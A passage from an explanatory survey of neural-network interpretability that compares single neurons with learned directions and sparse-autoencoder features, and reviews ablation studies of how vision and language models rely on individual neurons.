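People were significantly more accurate with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. If people either knew the answer or guessed, their accuracies in the matched experiment imply that they knew it in 70% of trials for directions and 52% for neurons. Matching the categories makes it harder to guess by category, so the larger gap in that experiment might mean that people had relied on such guesses more for neurons. However, the gap did not change by a statistically significant amount between the first two experiments. Adding synthesized images did not raise accuracy for either directions or neurons.

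The advantage of directions over neurons grew with depth. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that neurons in CaffeNet's later hidden layers had the most confusing images, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

Even so, people chose correctly for neurons in about three-quarters of the trials or more, far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gap of five to nine percentage points is much smaller than the contrast Bricken and colleagues found in their language model. The test may explain part of the difference, since the two-query task uses only extreme images.

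Colin and colleagues' comparison is also uneven, because it pairs a whole neuron with a direction that covers only the most common part of what activates it. Suppose that 200 of a neuron's top 300 photographs show cats and 100 show cars. The chosen direction will probably correspond to cats, so its reference images will all show cats, while the neuron's will show both. The cats are easier to recognize as a set, but nobody tested the direction for cars or any of the other eight. Understanding the neuron fully could require reading all ten directions, and the experiments do not show that this would be easier than reading one neuron.

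Colin and colleagues also measured how much the network's output depended on each neuron or direction. They set its activation to zero for the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded how far the output score fell. Removing directions had a significantly larger effect than removing neurons, except in the first of the network's four blocks of layers, and the difference increased with depth.

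They took this as evidence that the network relies more on the directions. But a direction usually spans many neurons, so removing it changes more of the layer. Suppose ten neurons are each active at 1 and each add 0.5 to the output score. Removing one neuron lowers the score by 0.5, while removing the direction in which all ten are equally active lowers it by 5. The direction would appear ten times as important even if each neuron had a clear meaning of its own. A fairer comparison would remove equally large parts of the layer's activity.

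### The problem of naming returns

Researchers who switch from neurons to learned features usually still name them by looking at the examples that activate them most strongly. An image synthesized for a direction can contain things that come from the image prior, just as one for a neuron can. The strongest examples can also leave out weaker triggers. The Arabic feature would have looked perfect from its top examples alone, but three-quarters of the tokens that barely activated it were not Arabic. Bricken and colleagues point out that weak activations have less influence on the model's output, which makes such errors less serious but does not remove them.

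Learned features also miss examples. The Arabic feature did not activate on several occurrences of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different feature activated on those instead. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this happens systematically when one feature is a special case of another, a pattern researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

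The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose that red things produce the activations (1, 0), circles produce (0, 1) and red circles produce (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction for "red" and one for "circle" needs both to describe a red circle, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), that direction alone can describe a red circle with a strength of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The lower penalty favors adding it. The "red" feature will then stay inactive for red circles, so it no longer detects red things in general, although all its top examples are red.

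These problems also affect studies of sparse autoencoders in vision models. A feature that responds to red things but not to red circles could get a perfect similarity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, since the images that activate it most strongly would all be alike. Klotz and colleagues' paired images are better suited to finding such gaps.

### Different runs give different features

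Two autoencoders trained on activations from the same network can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. This fits the results of Bricken and colleagues, who trained two copies of their language model and an autoencoder for each. Their features for Arabic, Hebrew and DNA sequences had close counterparts in the second copy, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92, but the researchers had picked these features because they were easy to define.

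Li and colleagues found that separately trained networks also differ in their neurons. But two researchers who study the same network will examine the same neurons. Any difference between two dictionaries for one network must come from the method.

In dictionary learning, a method can recover the true directions under certain conditions if they are close enough to perpendicular. If they overlap too much, different combinations of directions can produce the same activations, and there is no way to tell from the data which combination is right. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, strong overlap is likely in large language models because many of the things they represent are related.

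The learned features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. This can separate two meanings of "bank", but it can also produce much finer distinctions. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained contains over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they had to choose the number of facets for a neuron by hand. Researchers also choose the number of learned features, so that number does not measure how many concepts the network has.

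When researchers have labeled examples of a known concept, they can fit a direction to it directly, much as Fong and Vedaldi did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that such methods often outperform sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at changing a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have the advantage that they can find features nobody was looking for.

### Features from a scrambled network

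A sparse autoencoder can find patterns in activations even if the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys any structure that came from training.

The autoencoder still found features that were easy to name. Many responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to text from a recognizable source, such as computer code, but the selection seemed arbitrary to the researchers. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

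That conclusion seems reasonable for features more complex than a single token. But the features for "file" and "nature" show that a clear name is not evidence that a network has learned a concept. Any network that receives different tokens as different lists of numbers can preserve some of these differences, even if its weights are scrambled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory", citing later work by Heap and co-workers as one of its reasons.

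A feature's effect on the output is better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about what the rest of the network does with the activations. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched the feature's name. Patterns in the data could explain when a feature is active, but they could explain these effects only if the model used those patterns.

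### Compact circuits made of neurons

Many researchers turned to learned features because they believed neurons were too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They compared neurons with learned features by looking for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour.

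In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons computes activations, which another weight matrix mixes into the block's output. Earlier studies used the numbers in this output as the baseline for neurons. Like word embeddings, the output has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a single number in it to have a meaning of its own. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

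Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each type of sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the neurons by their estimated effect on m, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They fixed all other neurons at their average activations and calculated

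faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, m should then fall to its value with nothing.

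With the usual method for estimating each unit's effect, circuits of learned features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A different method, relevance patching, eliminated this difference. It simplifies the network's nonlinear steps when computing the gradient, but the final tests used the original network. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, counting a neuron once for each token at which the circuit uses it. Neurons also describe the layer exactly, whereas a learned dictionary always leaves an error.

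In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that handled separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons.

These results weaken the argument that learned features are necessary for finding circuits. They provide less evidence about whether each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that signals a plural subject in these sentences might also respond to Korean text, and the test would miss this because its sentences contain no Korean. Even a compact circuit of 200 neurons is a distributed code for whether the subject is singular or plural. The comparison used ready-made dictionaries, so better ones might produce smaller circuits, but results for two other models also supported the conclusion.

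*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Tigges and co-workers, reports similar signs in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions of neurons can predict strong activations. This result does not show whether the same descriptions also fit weaker activations, where the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model did badly.

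### Training networks to have readable neurons

Researchers could avoid the choice between neurons and directions by training networks in which each neuron has one meaning. An early attempt, softmax linear units, suppresses neurons with smaller sums by multiplying each neuron's sum by its share in a softmax over the whole layer. If a layer has two neurons with sums of 4 and 1, their activations become 3.81 and 0.05, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. More neurons then had a clear meaning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the suppressed neurons still carried many mixed features at low activations, and a later step that rescales the activations could make those activations large again.

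Bricken and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain why using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose the text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token.

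- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts correctly for A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a network's design cannot produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning. But the example assumes that the model has too few neurons for its features. A design can also make neurons much clearer without giving every one a single meaning. The model built for this purpose in *Sparse Transformer*, for instance, had far more predictable neurons than the ordinary models it was compared with.

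Later work has limited the connections between neurons instead of their activity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero after each training step. The share of weights kept gradually falls, in some models to less than 1%. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, which makes its function easier to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

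*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for explanations of single weights. It finds them for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in an ordinary comparison model. However, a sparse model is less capable than an ordinary model of the same size and takes much more computing to train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is difficult. Researchers can also train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. Without such maps, researchers can learn little from a readable sparse model about what the neurons in an ordinary network do.

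In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues added a three-layer module to CLIP, a network that matches images to text. The module has a separate group of neurons for each broad category of image, and each layer learns without gradients from later layers. The neurons compute nonlinear functions of CLIP's activations, so they can respond to concepts that no single direction represents. In the examples shown, neurons in the first layer responded to particular objects such as eggnog, those in the second to groups of objects such as chains, padlocks and hooks, and those in the third to settings such as water in the background.

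Tang and colleagues had a language model describe what each neuron's top 20 images had in common, and two language models then judged whether the description fitted each image. They judged that it did for about 83% of the images from 430 neurons. This is limited evidence that each neuron has a single meaning, because the researchers had selected neurons whose top images were alike, tested each description on the same images used to write it, and tested no other images, which could have revealed false alarms. They did not report the same score for CLIP's own neurons or for a sparse autoencoder, so the result does not show that the module's neurons are clearer than either.

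*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a single neuron can represent a concept in a layer with a privileged basis, and cites work by Arora and colleagues as evidence that these neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In other parts of a language model, researchers need a method for finding directions. The survey treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts. It advises researchers to present the features from a sparse autoencoder as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features", and to check each important feature by removing or activating it.

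## Does the network rely on the neuron?

Even a neuron that responds to every teapot and to nothing else is a concept detector only if the network relies on it to identify teapots. A preferred input can't show this, because the search for one maximizes the neuron's activation, which depends only on the layers between the image and the neuron. The search doesn't involve the later layers, which turn that activation into an answer. Setting all the neuron's outgoing weights to zero would leave its preferred image unchanged but remove its effect on the rest of the network.

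Tests with photographs have the same limitation. *LINE* (2026) describes a method for naming neurons in image classifiers and checks some of the names by using an image-editing model to remove only the named object from a photograph. Removing volcanoes reduced the activation of a "volcano" neuron in a ResNet50 almost to zero, and removing steam trains did the same for a "steam train" neuron. This is good evidence about what activates the two neurons. To learn how the neurons affect the network's output, researchers have to change the activations themselves and observe the result.

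### Ablation and its pitfalls

The usual way to test whether a network relies on a neuron is ablation, which fixes the neuron's activation at one value for every input, normally zero or its average over many inputs, and leaves the rest of the network alone. If the network then makes more mistakes, it seems to have been using the neuron. However, ablation can miss or exaggerate a neuron's importance.

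Removing a single neuron can fail to reveal its importance when other neurons do the same job. Suppose that neurons a₁ and a₂ both have an activation of 1 for teapots and 0 otherwise, and that the next layer signals "teapot" whenever a₁ + a₂ exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1 for teapots, so each one appears useless. Removing both makes the network miss every teapot.

Exaggeration can happen when the fixed value is one that the neuron never normally takes. Suppose that a neuron's activation a is always 2, and that a neuron in the next layer computes

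ReLU(a + t − 2),

where t is evidence for a teapot, between 0 and 1, that comes from elsewhere. The result is normally t. Setting a to zero makes the sum negative for every image, so the network again misses every teapot, although the first neuron carries no information about teapots at all. Fixing a at its average of 2 changes nothing.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most and measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting these neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect also appeared on ten new questions.

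But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. Their activations barely varied by country, typically differing from their average by 0.12 when their size was about 2.5. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model depended on, and there was no sign that it removed information about any particular capital. The most common control, a comparison with random neurons, did not reveal this.

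*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zeros for this reason. It replaces each activation with the one the same neuron has in an alternative run of the model, which keeps the values within their natural range. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing neurons at their average activations did more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One possible reason is that many neurons are inactive for most inputs, so zero is their most common value and they rarely take their average value.

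### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively to one class are the ones a network needs most. They calculated each neuron's class selectivity, the measure that Gale and colleagues later criticized. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

A neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had little effect when removed. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons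 was no more harmful than removing others.

Heavy reliance on single neurons can be a sign that a network will do poorly on new images. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed neurons. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labeled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

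They concluded that finding optimal inputs for single neurons, as activation maximization does, "may be misleading". However, they had measured selectivity only for classes, and noted that neurons selective for other features might behave differently.

### Losses in individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage to particular classes. They removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured the change in accuracy for each class. One conv5 neuron in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

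An example with 1,000 equally common classes shows how both groups can be right.

| Neuron removed | Loss in its worst class | Loss in each other class | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective neuron | 30 points | 0 | 0.03 points |
| Unselective neuron | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The unselective neuron is about three times as important when measured by overall accuracy, but the selective neuron is 300 times as important when measured by the loss in the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their places network. Removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a smaller loss in overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but a larger loss in the class it affected most.

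For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowers the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance, but chance alone would rarely produce losses this large. Suppose that removing a neuron changes the network's answer for ten of the 200 test photographs in each class, and that each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The accuracy of a class would then typically shift by 1.6 points, and the largest loss among the 365 classes would be about 5 points.

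Zhou and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, using a rotation of the layer like the one in Network Dissection. Removing a neuron usually lowered accuracy on its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so a general loss of information from the layer does not fully explain the drop. Each class still depends on several neurons. Removing the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random neurons made little difference.

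### Reliance for a class and reliance for a concept

If removing the neuron lowers accuracy on bedrooms, the network uses the neuron to recognize bedrooms. But the neuron might respond to pillows, patterned fabric or the general look of a bedroom rather than to beds. The pattern of losses across classes gives better evidence of what it represents. If it represents beds, removing it should lower accuracy on several classes that have beds in common and not on others.

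Some of the examples from Zhou and colleagues fit this prediction. The bed neuron mattered for both youth hostels and bedrooms. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a neuron for trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common apart from their lettering. These cases support the idea that the network uses each neuron for its concept, although the researchers chose them as illustrations. A stricter test would compare photographs within one class. If the network uses the bed neuron to detect beds, removing it should harm the recognition of bedrooms more when a bed is visible than when it is out of view.

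In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied how many neurons a network relies on to recognize a class. They used a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scenes and removed neurons from its last convolutional layer, which has 512. They ranked the neurons by their importance to each class on the training photographs, then measured how much removing them reduced accuracy on new photographs. For single classes, they tested how well the network could tell the class from all others, using a balanced test on which guessing scores 50%.

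| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognizes and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network rejects nearly all the other scenes, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognizes 28% without the four neurons and 7% without the 20. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

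Network Dissection labeled the four most important neurons for ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow neuron alone lowers accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The result is strong evidence that the network uses these neurons to recognize ski resorts. It is weaker evidence that the network uses them for the concepts in their labels, because the labels come from a separate comparison between each neuron's activity and the parts of images that show the concept.

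*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a more direct test for faces. The study silenced the face-selective neurons in the first five layers of a vision network and measured the responses in the sixth. Responses to faces fell sharply relative to responses to other categories. Neurons in the sixth layer evidently depended on the earlier ones for their response to faces, whatever the network's final answer was. But the study silenced whole groups of neurons, so it doesn't show that any one of them was a face detector.

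### Trees and doors in an image generator

A generator offers another way to separate concepts from classes, because researchers can count the objects in its output. Bau and colleagues studied a GAN trained on photographs of churches. A generator's neurons are active before the image exists, so they do not detect objects, but their activity may match where objects later appear. The researchers picked the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity best matched trees and set those neurons to zero. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed much the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

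They also chose 20 neurons for doors and forced them to a high value at different places in the image. This often added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never added one to the sky or a tree. The effect of these neurons therefore depends on the rest of the network.

This is better evidence than the ski-resort result that the network uses a concept, because the researchers chose the neurons for their match with trees and then measured the effect on trees. But the evidence is about groups of 20 neurons, and nearly half of the tree area remained without them, so other neurons must also help to draw trees. A single neuron in a similar generator for kitchens showed the same redundancy. Its activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but some images had large windows when it was inactive.

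### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show what a finished network depends on. A network that has learned to use a bed neuron will do worse without it, even if the network could have learned to recognize bedrooms equally well in some other way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective the neurons became during training. They minimized

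loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity),

where a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They left out the output layer. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

| Network and training images | Reduction in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
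| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | About 1% lower |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest setting for ResNet18 accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network might reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to other directions. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity. Except in the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity to other directions. In those two layers, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before,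 so the networks could still have represented classes along directions that spanned several neurons.

These results show that a classifier does not need highly class-selective neurons. They don't contradict the losses that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a network can rely on neurons that a differently trained network would do without. The penalty also applies to selectivity for classes, not concepts. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, so a neuron with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else averages 1 for any one animal class and 5/9 across the other nine classes. Its class selectivity is only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9) ≈ 0.29, so a mild penalty could leave this perfect animal detector almost unchanged. A twentyfold reduction in selectivity, which lowers the average for ResNet20 from 0.22 to about 0.01, allows far fewer such neurons.

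### Recent tests in language models and other networks

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons in a Sudoku-solving model that respond to a "naked single", a cell in which only one digit is still possible. The researchers collected 1,000 boards with two such cells. On each board, they took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and fixed them at their average activation. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly.

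The second cell is a good control, because general damage to the model should have affected both. The result supports the use of single neurons, or very few, for a precisely defined condition on the board. But each of these neurons corresponds to one move, and according to the paper it acts in the final layer, where it makes the model select that move. It is therefore more like an output neuron of an image classifier than a hidden neuron that responds to snow.

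Researchers can also raise a neuron's activation instead of removing it. *TopK Language Models* (2025) added a constant to one neuron's activation at every position in a text. Raising a neuron associated with work made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about work, and raising another led to text about energy. These effects match the neurons' concepts, not just a class label. However, they show only that an unusually high activation can produce the concept. The model may not need the neuron when it writes about work normally. The model also has a modified architecture, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models.

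Yavuz tested how many neurons it takes to change an ordinary model's answer. The questions had two steps. For example, one went from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

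Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough to change the answer, and in the others the smallest sufficient set had two to eight neurons. In 17 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A researcher who had found only one of these sets might have concluded that the model stores the intermediate answer there.

The neurons also don't clearly stand for Simba. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the margin by 85% or more as well, so part of the effect came from disturbing the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that changing sets of 4 to 32 neurons was enough to steer a model towards a concept or a task. Sets for related concepts shared more neurons, which suggests that the neurons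 are related to the concepts, but as parts of a group.

Other recent tests show only that a network uses certain neurons for a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) removed 2% of the channels in an image classifier, chosen for their contribution to the class "black widow". Accuracy for that class fell greatly, while other classes were largely unaffected. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model affected the matching classes more than removing random neurons did. But in a test on musical genres, accuracy for country and pop improved after their class-specific neurons were removed. A neuron can therefore be selective for a class and still contribute to mistakes about it.

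Sometimes the chosen neurons matter no more than others. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed hidden states that an earlier analysis had singled out, and the models did worse on a grammar test. Removing random hidden states lowered their performance by almost the same amount.
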